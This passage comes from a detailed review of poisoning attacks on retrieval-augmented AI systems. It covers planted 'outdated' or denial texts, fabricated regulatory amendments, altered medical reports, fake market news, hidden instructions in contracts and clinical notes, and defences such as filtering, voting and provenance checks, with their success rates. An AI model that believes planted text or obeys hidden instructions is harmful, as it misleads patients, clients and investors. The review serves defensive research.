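| Cites invented authorities (One Shot Dominance) | 73.9% | 49.3% | 38.0% |
| Instructs the model to give the false answer | 77.8% | 57.8% | 54.7% |
| Calls the genuine answer outdated (CorruptRAG) | 76.5% | 64.7% | 78.7% |
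| Denies the genuine answer (DenialRAG) | 83.5% | 53.2% | 39.7% |

The one-text version of PoisonedRAG succeeded on an average of 51% of Natural Questions across the eight models, close to the 46% that the formula predicts.

The frontier models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash) resisted most of the attacks more often than weaker models did, but newer models were not always more resistant. GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable than the older GPT-4o to all five attacks, and a planted instruction worked on it 91% to 99% of the time. GPT-5.5 was much harder to mislead with a denial, but it accepted the "outdated" framing on 76% of Natural Questions, 91% of HotpotQA and 69% of MS MARCO questions. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may behave differently.

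Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because a strong model can compare a flat contradiction with what it learned in training, but can't use that training to detect whether a fact has changed since. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, the bank is vulnerable, because its payment limit changes from time to time and a planted notice of a new limit would look much like a genuine one.

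They also found that removing the denial from the planted text reduced the success rate by 17 points on average, while adding genuine texts around it made little difference. On two small models, one planted text among 20 still succeeded on 83% and 93% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset. In PoisonedRAG, by contrast, genuine texts made the attack less effective. An attacker with a persuasive text may therefore not need the repetition that swayed models in the tests by Schuster and colleagues.

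*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the "outdated" idea into a short narrative. The planted text mentions the old answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists institutions that supposedly accept the new one. On four small models (4 to 8 billion parameters), the attack succeeded on 86–91% of Natural Questions, 74–80% of HotpotQA and 61–63% of MS MARCO questions. PoisonedRAG with one planted text had a success rate of 22–46% on the same models.

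These rates come from very small corpora. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed between 115 and 127 genuine passages and added 100 planted texts, one for each question, so almost half of the corpus was false. For HotpotQA, a third was false. Only the MS MARCO test, with 9,139 genuine passages, made the planted texts hard to retrieve, and one reached the top five for 66% of questions. The attack succeeded on about 62% of questions, so the models gave the false answer about 94% of the time when they read a planted text (62/66). Most failed attacks therefore failed because no planted text was retrieved. The 94% may be an underestimate, since the 66% includes texts planted for other questions.

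Lu and colleagues report that their method matched its best rival or beat it by up to 11 percentage points. With 100 questions per test, chance can produce differences of about 10 points. They also ran each test only once and may have drawn different questions for different methods. Their results support the claim that one well-written text is often enough, but are too noisy to show which kind of text works best.

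### What the design leaves out

All these rates assume that the attacker has already placed a text in the corpus. The chance of a successful attack on an organisation includes that step:

P(attack succeeds) = P(text enters the corpus) × P(retrieved) × P(believed, given retrieved)

If the bank's checks at ingestion stopped 95% of planted files, a text with a 46% success rate once inside the corpus would succeed 0.05 × 0.46 = 2.3% of the time overall. None of these experiments measures the probability that a planted file gets in, which depends on who can write to the corpus. That probability would be close to 1 for a member of staff with access to the shared drive.

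Except in trigger-based attacks, the attacker also knows the question, and the planted text often begins with an exact copy of it. Real users word their questions differently, so Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each question after they had planted the texts. The attack success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. The attacker therefore needs to know roughly what people will ask, which is not hard when many people need the same fact, such as a payment limit that applies to every branch of a bank.

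The questions have short factual answers, such as a name, a date or a number. Zou and colleagues chose such questions because a program can recognise these answers in a reply. Their attack also succeeded 97% of the time on a task in which the system judges whether a claim is true, but the answer there is only a label. A lawyer who asks whether a clause is enforceable expects several paragraphs with conditions and exceptions. A planted text might change only one exception, and the usual attack success rate would not reflect that.

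As in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, the models had learned many of the answers in training, so the results may understate the danger for internal facts such as the bank's limit. They may overstate the danger where a professional reads the answer, since these experiments included no one who could notice an error. Experiments on medical, legal and financial collections address some of these gaps.

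### Tests of a whole pipeline

In *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) tried to make their test more like a real application. They built a question-answering system with LangChain, a popular toolkit, and mostly kept its recommended settings. They planted whole documents, which the system split into passages, and reworded the questions so that the attacker did not know their exact wording. The corpus held 119 genuine documents that answered the questions and 3,000 unrelated ones. The main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

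Planting one document with no special tuning led the system to give only the attacker's answer to 19% of questions. The better methods of adding text to improve the document's ranking raised this to about 40%, but several others did no better than the untuned document.

Some attacks failed because the system split the document into passages. The attack produced the false answer 24% of the time when a copy of the question was at the top of the document, and 39% when the copy came directly before the false statement. With the question at the top, the system could put it and the false statement in different passages, so the passage that ranked well contained nothing false. The later one-document attacks are less exposed to this problem. DenialRAG's texts have at most 100 words, which would usually fit in one 1,000-character passage, the size that Jamil and colleagues used in their medical system.

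Much of the apparent gap between 97% and 40% comes from differences in the tests. PoisonedRAG reached 97% with five planted texts and would have reached about 46% with one. Its program would also have counted replies that contained both the genuine and the false answer as successes, while De Stefano and colleagues put them in a separate group. Adding this group raises their best result for a copied question from 39% to 58%. A realistic pipeline therefore did not clearly protect users from a single planted text, although the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and corpora.

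Adjusting the system's settings did not help much either. De Stefano and colleagues combined the settings that had seemed safest, including GPT-4 as the model and 12 passages per question. The system then more often gave only the correct answer, but one attack still succeeded 43% of the time. In that attack, a model had rewritten the document to rank well and state its claim prominently. It worked because it changed what the model read as well as where the document ranked. The other attacks had mostly targeted the ranking, and the researchers expected future ones to target the answer too, as the one-document attacks of 2025 and 2026 do.

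Extra genuine documents gave some protection. In a smaller test with 20 questions, six planted documents succeeded about 60% of the time against one genuine document and about 45% against four. A fact repeated on many independent web pages is therefore harder to overturn than one found in a single place. The bank's payment limit is in only one policy, and copying that policy to several folders to counter planted documents would leave more old versions to withdraw when the limit changes.

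## Experiments on medical, legal, financial and regulatory collections

The general experiments mostly used questions about single facts from Wikipedia and the web. Attacks on professional collections could be harder or easier. A model trained on a lot of medical text may reject a false medical claim, but it has probably learned much less about which EU regulations repealed others, and nothing about a bank's own payment limit.

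Few experiments on professional texts test both whether the system retrieves a planted text and whether the model then relies on it. Many put the false text directly into the prompt, so they measure only the second step. A planted document would usually succeed less often than the measured rates, because the system would not always retrieve it.

### Medical errors that models correct and errors they accept

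In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that search by image. These systems take a patient's chest X-ray, find the most similar X-ray in their corpus, and give the model that image and its written report as evidence.

Their attack, M3Att, does not require the attacker to know what anyone will ask, but it does require a sample of the corpus, which the researchers think an attacker could extract by querying the system. They sorted the sample images into 40 groups by embedding and calculated a typical embedding for each group. They then adjusted the pixels of one real image per group to bring its embedding close to the typical one. No pixel changed by more than 16 steps on a 255-step scale, so the picture looked almost the same. Chest X-rays resemble one another so closely that an image near a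 group's typical embedding is also near many of the X-rays that clinicians will submit. The 40 planted images made up less than 1% of the corpus in every test.

GPT-5 rewrote the report attached to each planted image in three ways:

- It changed the severity, for example from "acute" to "chronic".
- It replaced the diagnosis with one that looks similar on an X-ray and is about as common, such as pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) for viral pneumonia.
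- It changed the advice, for example from an immediate CT scan to a follow-up in six months.

The researchers chose small changes because models often correct or reject blunt medical errors. A report naming a disease that does not fit the image conflicts with what the model learned in training. Competent doctors can disagree about whether a finding is acute or chronic, so the model's training gives it no strong reason to reject the report on that point. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers compared their altered reports with unaltered ones, and their whole method with an older text-only attack, but they did not test blunt errors on the same images.

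The experiments tested five models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5 and the medical model LLaVA-Med) on two collections of chest X-rays and three of tissue slides. On average, the attack reduced performance by 8.78% compared with the same systems using a clean corpus. The effect varied widely, as GPT-5's scores show on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Test | No retrieval | Clean corpus | Poisoned corpus | Poisoned corpus, only questions where the system retrieved a planted image |
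|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, IU-XRay (yes/no questions) | 88 | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR (yes/no questions) | 61 | 73 | 63 | 50 |
| Colorectal tissue slides (classification) | 45 | 92 | 77 | 0 |

Prior knowledge protected GPT-5 on the first test, where it scored 88 without retrieval. On the tissue slides, it depended on the corpus for about half of its score, and a planted image lowered that score to the level of guessing.

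The system retrieved only one image and report per question, which favoured the attacker because the model never saw a genuine report beside the planted one. The researchers tried filtering out images and texts that were unusually similar to or different from the rest, and pairs in which the image and text did not match, but the system still retrieved the planted images about as often.

### Hidden instructions in clinical text

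The highest success rates in medicine come from experiments in which the attacker's text went directly into the prompt. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* reports that injected text led three commercial models to give unsafe advice in 102 of 108 simulated conversations with patients. Some of the injections were fake guidelines and meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones). Two of the models gave unsafe advice in every conversation, and the third did so in 30 of 36.

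In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) added malicious instructions to prompts that contained real patient notes. GPT-4o's rate of recommending vaccination fell from 88% to 6%, and its rate of recommending dangerous drug combinations rose from 1% to 61%. PMC-Llama, a small medical model, resisted the attacks better than most models, apparently because it followed instructions poorly in general.

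In both experiments the attacker could write to the prompt, which is more access than a planted document gives. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) is closer to the hospital's situation because it hid the instruction in a clinical note. The instruction was meant to make a summary leave out a disease or a prescription favour two particular drugs. The paper mainly examined whether monitoring could detect the attack.

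### Altered legislation and hostile contracts

Law differs from medicine in that a legal text can be accurate but no longer apply. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU legal act affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its validity. Each model answered with no text, with the correct texts and with altered ones. The altered texts had different dates, scope or relations between the acts, and pointed to a wrong answer without stating it. The researchers did the same with medical exam questions, changing details such as symptoms. The prompt allowed the models to disregard text that seemed misleading. Random guessing would score 25%.

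| Model | Law: no text | Law: correct text | Law: altered text | Medicine: no text | Medicine: correct text | Medicine: altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 47% | 68% | 32% | 63% | 64% | 12% |
| Qwen 3 (8 billion) | 50% | 86% | 20% | 67% | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 63% | 93% | 13% | 84% | 86% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 98% | 14% | 87% | 90% | 19% |

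Correct legal text helped every model a lot, while correct medical text added only one to three points, so these models depend on retrieval much more in law. Molfetta and colleagues also conclude that models defer more to misleading text in law than in medicine, but their figures support this clearly only for the two GPT-OSS models. Gemini's scores fell almost as far in medicine as in law, and Llama's fell further in medicine. Larger models were not more resistant in law, where the smallest model in the table did best with altered text.

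Altering only part of the legal text was enough to make retrieval worse than no retrieval. With about a fifth of the text altered, the smaller GPT-OSS model answered 36% of the questions correctly, compared with 54% when it had no text at all.

Contracts pose a different problem because the other side writes them. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) planted sentences in commercial contracts that told an AI reviewer to leave out a finding, report something false or skip part of the analysis. They tested 11 openly downloadable programs meant to detect such instructions. Some flagged up to 92% of the 683 genuine contracts in the researchers' own collection, while others flagged almost nothing. Contracts are full of commands such as "the supplier shall", so a planted command is hard to distinguish by its wording. Five simple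 text patterns caught 22% of the planted instructions and flagged only 0.3% of genuine contracts, and no detector beat them on both counts. General-purpose models did much better when prompted to consider whom an instruction addressed and what it would do. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged no genuine contract in either of two collections.

The experiment tested whether a program could detect the instructions, not whether an AI reviewer would obey them. Heimann and colleagues write that few real cases are on record and that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first security evaluation of how legal AI systems take in contracts. Neither legal experiment planted a false judgment in a searchable collection of case law and tested how a lawyer's AI assistant then answered.

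### Fabricated amendments to building rules

The most thorough test on a regulatory collection is in Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026). The thesis used the UK government's official guidance on building regulations, divided into 850 passages. The 150 test questions asked for values such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and 93 concerned life safety.

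The first attack followed PoisonedRAG and planted passages that combined a copy of the question with a false rule. With five passages per question, the system gave the false value for 33 of the 150 questions, or 22%, far below the 97% that Zou and colleagues measured. The gap is partly due to stricter scoring, which counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the false value and omitted the true one in at least two of three attempts. The model also read more genuine text, and its answers cited about seven genuine sources for every five planted passages. But about 60% of the answers omitted the true value, so the attack often kept the correct information out of an answer even when it failed to produce the false value.

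A second attack planted a fabricated "amendment booklet" dated 2026 that changed one value. The thesis tested this with three rules, on this corpus and on a larger one of 70 documents that included genuine amendment booklets. All 18 answers repeated the false value and stated that the amendment had replaced the original rule. For example, the system gave the height of guarding at the edge of a roof as 1,100 mm in the older text and 1,000 mm now. The scoring program marked 10 of the 18 answers as correct because they still contained the true value, even though anyone following them would have built to the false one.

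Three cases is a small sample, but the result agrees with the tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, in which even GPT-5.5 usually accepted a planted text that called the true answer outdated.

The wording of the answers did not warn readers of errors. Planting passages in the corpus lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points but lowered the share of answers in firm language, such as "must" or "shall", by only 4.3 points. In a later test, the model rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. With the poisoned corpus, it gave the top rating to three-quarters of its answers, and only 62% of those were correct. With the clean corpus, 91% of its top-rated answers were correct.

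### A manifest of approved documents

The thesis also tested three defences, alone and in combination, on 72 questions under a further attack that targeted the links between rules. The manifest check prioritised passages from approved documents, which were listed with their content hashes. The graph check removed values that contradicted a table of official ones. The answer check used a second model to compare each sentence with its cited source and withheld the answer if the source did not support it.

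| Defence | Gave the false value | Refused to answer | Correct on attacked questions | Correct on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Manifest check | 2% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Graph check | 17% | 0% | 45% | 87% |
| Answer check | 5% | 72% | 5% | 15% |

The answer check nearly matched the manifest check on attack success rate, but only by refusing most questions, including legitimate ones. The manifest check was the most effective because it removed every planted passage from what the model read, without judging whether any passage was true. The test made this easy, since every genuine document was on the list. One variant of the check, which used the graph differently to look for suspicious passages, lowered accuracy by 32 points on a clean corpus.

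A few false answers still got through, and none of them cited a planted passage. The reason lies in how the system, an open-source program called LightRAG, stores information:

1. At ingestion, a model reads every document and lists the things it mentions, such as "escape stair", and the relations between them.
2. It writes a short description of each thing and each relation, and merges descriptions from different documents. The merged text does not record which document each part came from.
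3. When someone asks a question, the system gives the model relevant passages together with relevant descriptions.

The manifest check applied only to passages, and only at the third step, after the model had copied the false claim into the descriptions. If the bank used such a system, its manifest could exclude the false "quick guide", but the description of "second approver" might still give the limit as £50,000.

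To measure how much text takes this route, the thesis used a genuine amendment and 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered three correctly without the amendment, 16 when it was indexed and listed in the manifest, and 17 when it was indexed but missing from the manifest. For 14 of the 16 questions where the source could be traced, the amendment's wording appeared in the descriptions, and it never appeared in the passages. Checking the manifest before indexing prevents this, because the system then never reads an unapproved document.

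These results come from one system and one language model, and mostly from a small corpus of official guidance. On a larger collection that contains both old and new editions, the thesis tested only one of its attacks, the fabricated amendments, and none of its defences.

### False market news

Financial experiments have concentrated on news, where an attacker needs only a way to publish. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, studied systems that search recent news to forecast share prices, elections, sports results and economic figures. For each question they wrote one plausible but false article, without including instructions to the model or optimising the article for any retriever.

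Placing the false article directly in the model's input reversed 82% of the share forecasts that had pointed the other way, and 74% of those on other subjects. Rerunning the share forecasts without the false article reversed 17%. A genuine article in the same position changed 22% of decisions on share prices, compared with 64% for the false one, so the effect did not come merely from adding a document.

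Retrieval was the harder step. Four simple systems retrieved the article in 2% to 4% of runs, and one that combined keyword and meaning-based search did so in 15%. Publishing four versions of the same story did not help, but in a smaller test, writing it as four different kinds of news, about earnings, competitors, the share price and the wider economy, raised the rate from 25% to 59%.

More thorough systems were more likely to retrieve the false article. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions, both of which run many searches per question. The rebuilt systems retrieved the article in about 90% of runs. They also read more genuine news, which diluted the article's effect. When the article was present, they reversed between 54% and 60% of opposing forecasts with three of the models, and over 90% with Grok 4.20. The later Ontario system also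 runs several searches per question, so it may be similarly likely to retrieve false articles.

Checking the articles one by one did not reliably separate false articles from genuine ones. Four models flagged 98% of the false articles as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones, because they had no way to confirm recent events. A genuine article with a single altered figure passed such a filter. Average accuracy did not reveal the attack either, because the attacker's chosen direction sometimes happened to be right, and those correct forecasts largely offset the wrong ones.

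Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested an agent that decides whether to buy, sell or hold 15 US stocks. Fabricated news changed its decision 62% of the time, while hidden instructions did so only 14% of the time. The agent was meant to trade on news, so a false report did not conflict with its instructions, but a command to ignore them did. Two 30-word reports changed the decision on every stock, but the same claim had no effect on any of them without a named source or a word such as "BREAKING". The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, but false factual reports still changed GPT-4o's decision 93% of the time, and GPT-5 did no better. These rates count any change in the order, including its size, and the researchers added the reports directly to the agent's input instead of having it find them.

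Neither experiment planted altered company filings in a corpus. The closest test material is *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), which tests whether models notice small false edits, such as a changed number or a reversed outlook, in 1,404 financial news items.

### Who can write, and what a subtle error costs

| Field | Who can write to the corpus | Example of a subtle error | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
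| Medicine | Staff, and outside suppliers of images, reports and articles | Follow-up in six months instead of an immediate scan | A patient's treatment comes too late |
| Law | The other party, for a contract; for legislation, whoever supplies the firm's copies | A changed date or a missing repeal | Advice based on a rule that does not apply |
| Building regulation | Whoever assembles the collection and adds amendments | Roof guarding 100 mm too low | An unsafe building that is expensive to correct |
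| Financial news | Anyone who can publish a post or press release | One altered figure | A losing trade, placed before anyone can check |

A manifest suits building rules because one government publishes them and there are few documents. A hospital could use one for its guidelines, but M3Att's planted images would be harder to exclude if the hospital approved whole outside datasets without checking each image. A law firm can check its copies of legislation against the official publisher's, but it can't reject a contract for being written by the other side, because it has to review that contract. A news feed can't have a complete list of approved articles, because its value lies in new ones.

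The fields also differ in how much time people have to notice false information. A radiologist can look at the scan again, and a lawyer can open the official text, if something prompts them to. Markets can react within minutes. Wang and Saxena cite an April 2013 incident in which hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The US stock market lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. In their tests, a successful injection led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 in the direction the attacker chose, without human involvement.

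## Tests of defences: checking where documents come from and what they say

A planted text does harm only if it enters the corpus, the system retrieves it and the model relies on it. Provenance checks act when a document arrives or when the system ranks it. Content filters remove suspicious passages after retrieval. Isolate-then-aggregate methods keep every passage but limit how much any one can influence the answer. Researchers judge each defence by how much it lowers the attack success rate and by how many ordinary questions the system still answers correctly.

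### Filtering suspicious passages

Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, built a filter that sits between the search and the model. It can apply three checks to the retrieved passages:

1. *Grouping.* A second embedding model, different from the one used for the search, embeds the passages again. The filter sorts them into three groups by similarity and keeps the largest group.
2. *Copied questions.* The filter compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage, where a planted text often repeats it, and discards the passage if most of the words match.
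3. *Prior knowledge.* A language model answers the question without any documents. The filter then discards passages that strongly contradict this answer, unless they show signs of a genuine update, and keeps any passage the model cannot judge. This check is slow, so by default it runs only when the grouping and copied-question checks disagree.

Munir and colleagues took 100 questions from each dataset. For each question, they planted five texts in the style of PoisonedRAG and gave the system 50 passages. The filter cut the attack success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. It restored accuracy under attack to 74% on Natural Questions, close to the 76% reached with no attack, but only to 58% on HotpotQA, whose questions need several texts, compared with 74% with no attack.

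Almost all of this protection came from the copied-question check, which alone reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions to 4%. An attacker can evade this check by rewording the question. The system still retrieved nearly all of the reworded texts, and the attack succeeded on 32% of Natural Questions and 44% of HotpotQA questions with the grouping and copied-question checks in place. Adding the prior-knowledge check lowered the Natural Questions rate to 15%, but increased the time per question from about a third of a second to between 16 and 19 seconds.

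The filter would also work poorly for the bank. When the system retrieved only five passages, the grouping became unreliable and the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. The prior-knowledge check cannot verify an internal payment limit. When Munir and colleagues tried this check on ten questions about events after the model's training, it could not judge any of the passages, though the other two checks still removed all 30 planted texts.

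Filters that look for hidden instructions miss plain false statements. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested the memory of an AI assistant, a store of past conversations that the assistant searches much as a RAG system searches its corpus. The memory's screening step caught 83% of hidden instructions in one test collection and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts full of suspicious words. Karunanidhi also planted 360 ordinary sentences with wrong facts, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. The screening rejected none of them, and accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. A filter could reject the playlist sentence only if it already knew the correct number, which would make storing that number in memory unnecessary.

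Better-written attacks are even harder to filter. *SilentRetrieval*, whose false passages often convinced Wikipedia editors, reports that simple filters did not stop these passages and that combining defences at the retrieval and answering stages worked best.

### Reading each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG. The model answers the question from each passage separately, so a false passage cannot change the answer it gives from a genuine one. The system then combines the answers, without trying to identify the bad passages.

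The simplest way to combine them is a vote. Suppose the bank's assistant retrieves five genuine passages. The third-ranked passage comes from the 2023 policy and gives a limit of £25,000, and the other four give the current limit of £10,000. The current limit wins by four votes to one. If an attacker gets false passages into the top five, they push out the lowest-ranked genuine ones and add votes for whatever limit the attacker chooses.

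| False passages in the top five | Genuine votes left | Lead of £10,000 among them | Worst result the attacker can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three for £10,000, one for £25,000 | 2 | £10,000 still wins, 3–2 |
| 2 | Two for £10,000, one for £25,000 | 1 | £25,000 wins, 3–2 |
| 3 | Two for £10,000 | 2 | £50,000 wins, 3–2 |

The correct answer is safe whenever its lead among the remaining genuine passages is larger than the number of false passages. With one false passage the lead is two, so no false text can change the result, no matter how persuasive it is or how well the attacker understands the defence. This guarantee does not hold with two or three false passages.

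The bank may have less protection than that, because voting depends on the corpus repeating a fact. If only one of the five passages states the limit and the model answers "I don't know" from the other four, the correct limit leads by one vote, and one false passage produces a tie.

Most answers are sentences, and a program cannot easily match answers that mean the same thing, such as "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest". RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each separate answer, counts how many answers contain each one and drops the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without the passages. Each answer can add only one to a keyword's count, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a word in a planted text. A second version, for longer answers, adds up the probabilities that the model gives each candidate next word based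 on each passage. Each probability is between 0 and 1, so one false passage can shift a word's total by at most 1.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method with ten passages, one of them false. They could prove that the system would answer 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions correctly whatever the false passage contained. For questions with short written answers, they could prove this for only 26% to 38%, although the system got 53% to 71% right when no one attacked it. Actual attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with 37% to 100% without the defence. The method took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

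RobustRAG's guarantee no longer holds when five of the ten retrieved passages are false, and the standard attack, which plants five texts per question, can reach that number. RobustRAG limits the effect of false passages after retrieval, but it does not limit how many the system retrieves.

RobustRAG also struggles when the answer is spread over several documents, because no single passage contains enough to answer the question. The size of the problem depends on its settings. When Munir and colleagues tested a simplified copy of RobustRAG under attack, it answered 5% of HotpotQA questions correctly in one configuration and 67% in another, though the second result comes from only 30 questions.

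*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also reads the passages separately, but uses the results to filter them instead of voting on answers. A small separate model reads the question alone and then with each passage. The method records how each passage changes the model's internal state, subtracts the change that all the passages share because they are on the same subject, and looks for the centre of the remaining changes. It keeps at most half of the passages, those nearest that centre, and the main model answers from them in a single step.

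Quan and colleagues prove that every passage their method keeps is genuine if fewer than half of the retrieved passages are false, the genuine ones cluster together and the false ones stand apart from them. An operator cannot check the last two conditions without already knowing which passages are false. Quan and colleagues present these two conditions as circumstances in which the method should work, and do not claim that every false text meets them.

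They compared the two methods directly. These figures are for Mistral-7B, a small open model, with one PoisonedRAG text among ten passages:

| | Correct answers with no attack (Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS MARCO) | Attack success rate (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71%, 73%, 82% | 40%, 60%, 34% |
| RobustRAG | 64%, 57%, 87% | 11%, 30%, 3% |
| RAGSentinel | 69%, 68%, 82% | 4%, 9%, 5% |

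RAGSentinel took about one second per question on Natural Questions, compared with about three for RobustRAG and half a second for the undefended system. It reduced accuracy more on another model, Llama 3.1, lowering the score on MS MARCO from 86% to 72% with no attack under way. Its protection weakened as the number of false passages rose, and with four or more, the attack succeeded more often than the system answered correctly.

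Both methods rely on the majority of documents, which can be out of date even without an attack. If four old documents give the limit as £25,000 and one new circular gives £10,000, the vote would return the old limit and the filter could well discard the circular.

### Admitting documents by origin

A provenance check assesses each passage by who issued it, regardless of how many passages agree. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) presents such a defence, designed for US government services that answer citizens' questions. The paper's two versions make quite different claims.

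The first version describes a system that requires each document to carry a valid attestation, ranks trusted sources higher and looks for contradictions between sources. Patil tested it with 500 passages, 63 attack documents and 200 questions.

| Defence and attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 8–13%, depending on the attacker |
| Provenance checks alone, against insiders | 8–11% |
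| Full design | 0% |
| Full design, against an insider who replaces a genuine document in place | 17.5% |

Checking signatures made almost no difference because the insiders had valid credentials. The in-place edits probably did the most damage because they replaced the genuine text with a false version, leaving the system less to compare that version with.

The 0% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Patil simulated the signing process, so the test did not show how the system would perform with real keys and staff. Patil also wrote simplified versions of the rival defences. The simulated RobustRAG did nearly as well as the full design, so for these attacks the experiment gives little reason to prefer checking origins to voting. The rate with no defence was also far below PoisonedRAG's, which left little room for any defence to stand out.

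The first version also gives an upper limit for attacks, where p is the share of the corpus that has a valid attestation:

attack success rate ≤ (1 − p) × undefended attack success rate

If the bank has attestations for 90% of its corpus and an undefended attack would succeed 10% of the time, the formula gives 0.1 × 10% = 1%.

This would be right if an attacker had one attempt and a 90% chance of being stopped, but an attacker can choose where to put a file. Suppose 90,000 of the bank's 100,000 passages come from signed documents and the other 10,000 from an upload folder that accepts anything. The attacker needs three passages and can put them all in the folder. The size of the folder does not affect how they rank, so the attack could succeed 10% of the time, as before. Signing 99% of the corpus would not help either if the folder stayed open.

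The formula also doesn't hold for an attacker with several attempts. If each file has an independent 10% chance of getting in, an attacker who submits five files has a 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% chance of getting at least one in.

Signatures protect the bank when they cover every document the assistant is allowed to use for a particular kind of question. If the assistant answers questions about payment limits only from signed policies, documents in the open folder cannot affect those answers, even if most of the corpus is unsigned.

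### Giving trusted sources more weight

Some questions have no signed source, so several researchers have proposed keeping every document but trusting some less. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) describes a system that produces one answer per source and weights each source's vote by its estimated reliability. If the bank treated its shared drive as one source, three false files there would share one vote instead of having three. With a weight of 4 for the policy library and 1 for the shared drive, a single genuine passage from the library would outvote them. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes how to add similar weights to RobustRAG by summing the weights of the passages behind each keyword instead of counting the passages.

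The difficulty is setting the weights. Estimating reliability usually takes human fact-checkers, and producing an answer for every source becomes expensive as sources multiply.

Adding trust to the ranking score is cheaper, and Karunanidhi's experiment shows how it can go wrong. The system scored each stored text roughly like this:

score = a × similarity + b × trust

Trust was 0 for text from untrusted channels, such as web pages, and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. An untrusted text could outrank a trusted one only if its lead in similarity exceeded 0.7 × b ÷ a, where a is the weight on similarity and b the weight on trust. With the product's original settings (a = 0.60, b = 0.15), the required lead was 0.175. The false statements had a lead of 0.32 because their wording followed the question, so the defence had no measurable effect. With a = 0.45 and b = 0.35, the required lead rose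 to 0.54, so their lead was too small.

| Weight on trust | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with no attack, when the answers came from untrusted channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 86% |
| Low (0.15) | 32% | Not tested |
| High (0.35) | 48% | 4% |

The high weight worked by shutting out untrusted text entirely, so the system never retrieved a correct answer that appeared only there. In the bank's case, the answer to a question about a supplier's machine might be only in the supplier's manual, and a heavy penalty on outside documents would hide it. The assistant in the experiment said it did not know in 96% of its answers, so the harm was mostly missing answers rather than false information.

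Karunanidhi instead recommends a quota on the share of retrieved text that may come from untrusted channels, but has not yet built it. With a limit of two passages in five, an outsider could never fill a majority of the places, however well the planted texts matched the question, and the supplier's manual could still appear. Two false passages out of five were enough to change most answers in the tests by Zou and colleagues, so the bank would probably need to combine a quota with separate reading.

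### Insiders with valid keys

None of these weights helps if the false text comes from the most trusted source. In the revised version of *RAGShield*, Patil states as a formal result that checking signatures alone does no better than having no defence when the attacker is an insider who holds a signing key.

Patil also found that changing a US tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 left a passage's embedding almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9998 to the original. Many embedding models average over all the tokens in a passage, so replacing a few out of several hundred barely changes the embedding, whether the figure changes by $1 or $50,000.

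The revised system therefore checks the numbers themselves, using text patterns to find dollar amounts and percentages and link each to what it describes, such as the standard deduction for a single person. It compares each figure with the corresponding figure in other documents and checks whether any change came at the time of year when the agency normally announces one. If three documents give the deduction as $15,000 and a new one gives $15,500, the system blocks the new passage.

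Patil tested it on 2,742 passages from five publications of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. It caught all 430 altered figures, while a similarity-based filter missed 82%. On a smaller test corpus, Patil's own versions of RobustRAG and two other defences missed 88% to 90%. Voting did badly because the altered passage was often the only one about its figure, so no other passages could outvote it.

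The choice of attacks favoured the new design. The system had recorded 199 kinds of figure, and all 430 attacks altered one of the 86 that appeared in at least two passages. The test therefore left out figures that appeared only once, which are the hardest to check. An attack counted as a success if the altered passage got past the defence, whether or not a model then repeated the false figure. Patil checked a model's answers to only eight questions, and the model was very small. It gave the false figure all eight times without the defence and answered seven questions correctly with it.

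Patil also tried to evade the system by rewording the false figures:

| Rewording of the figure | Tests in which it evaded the system |
|---|---|
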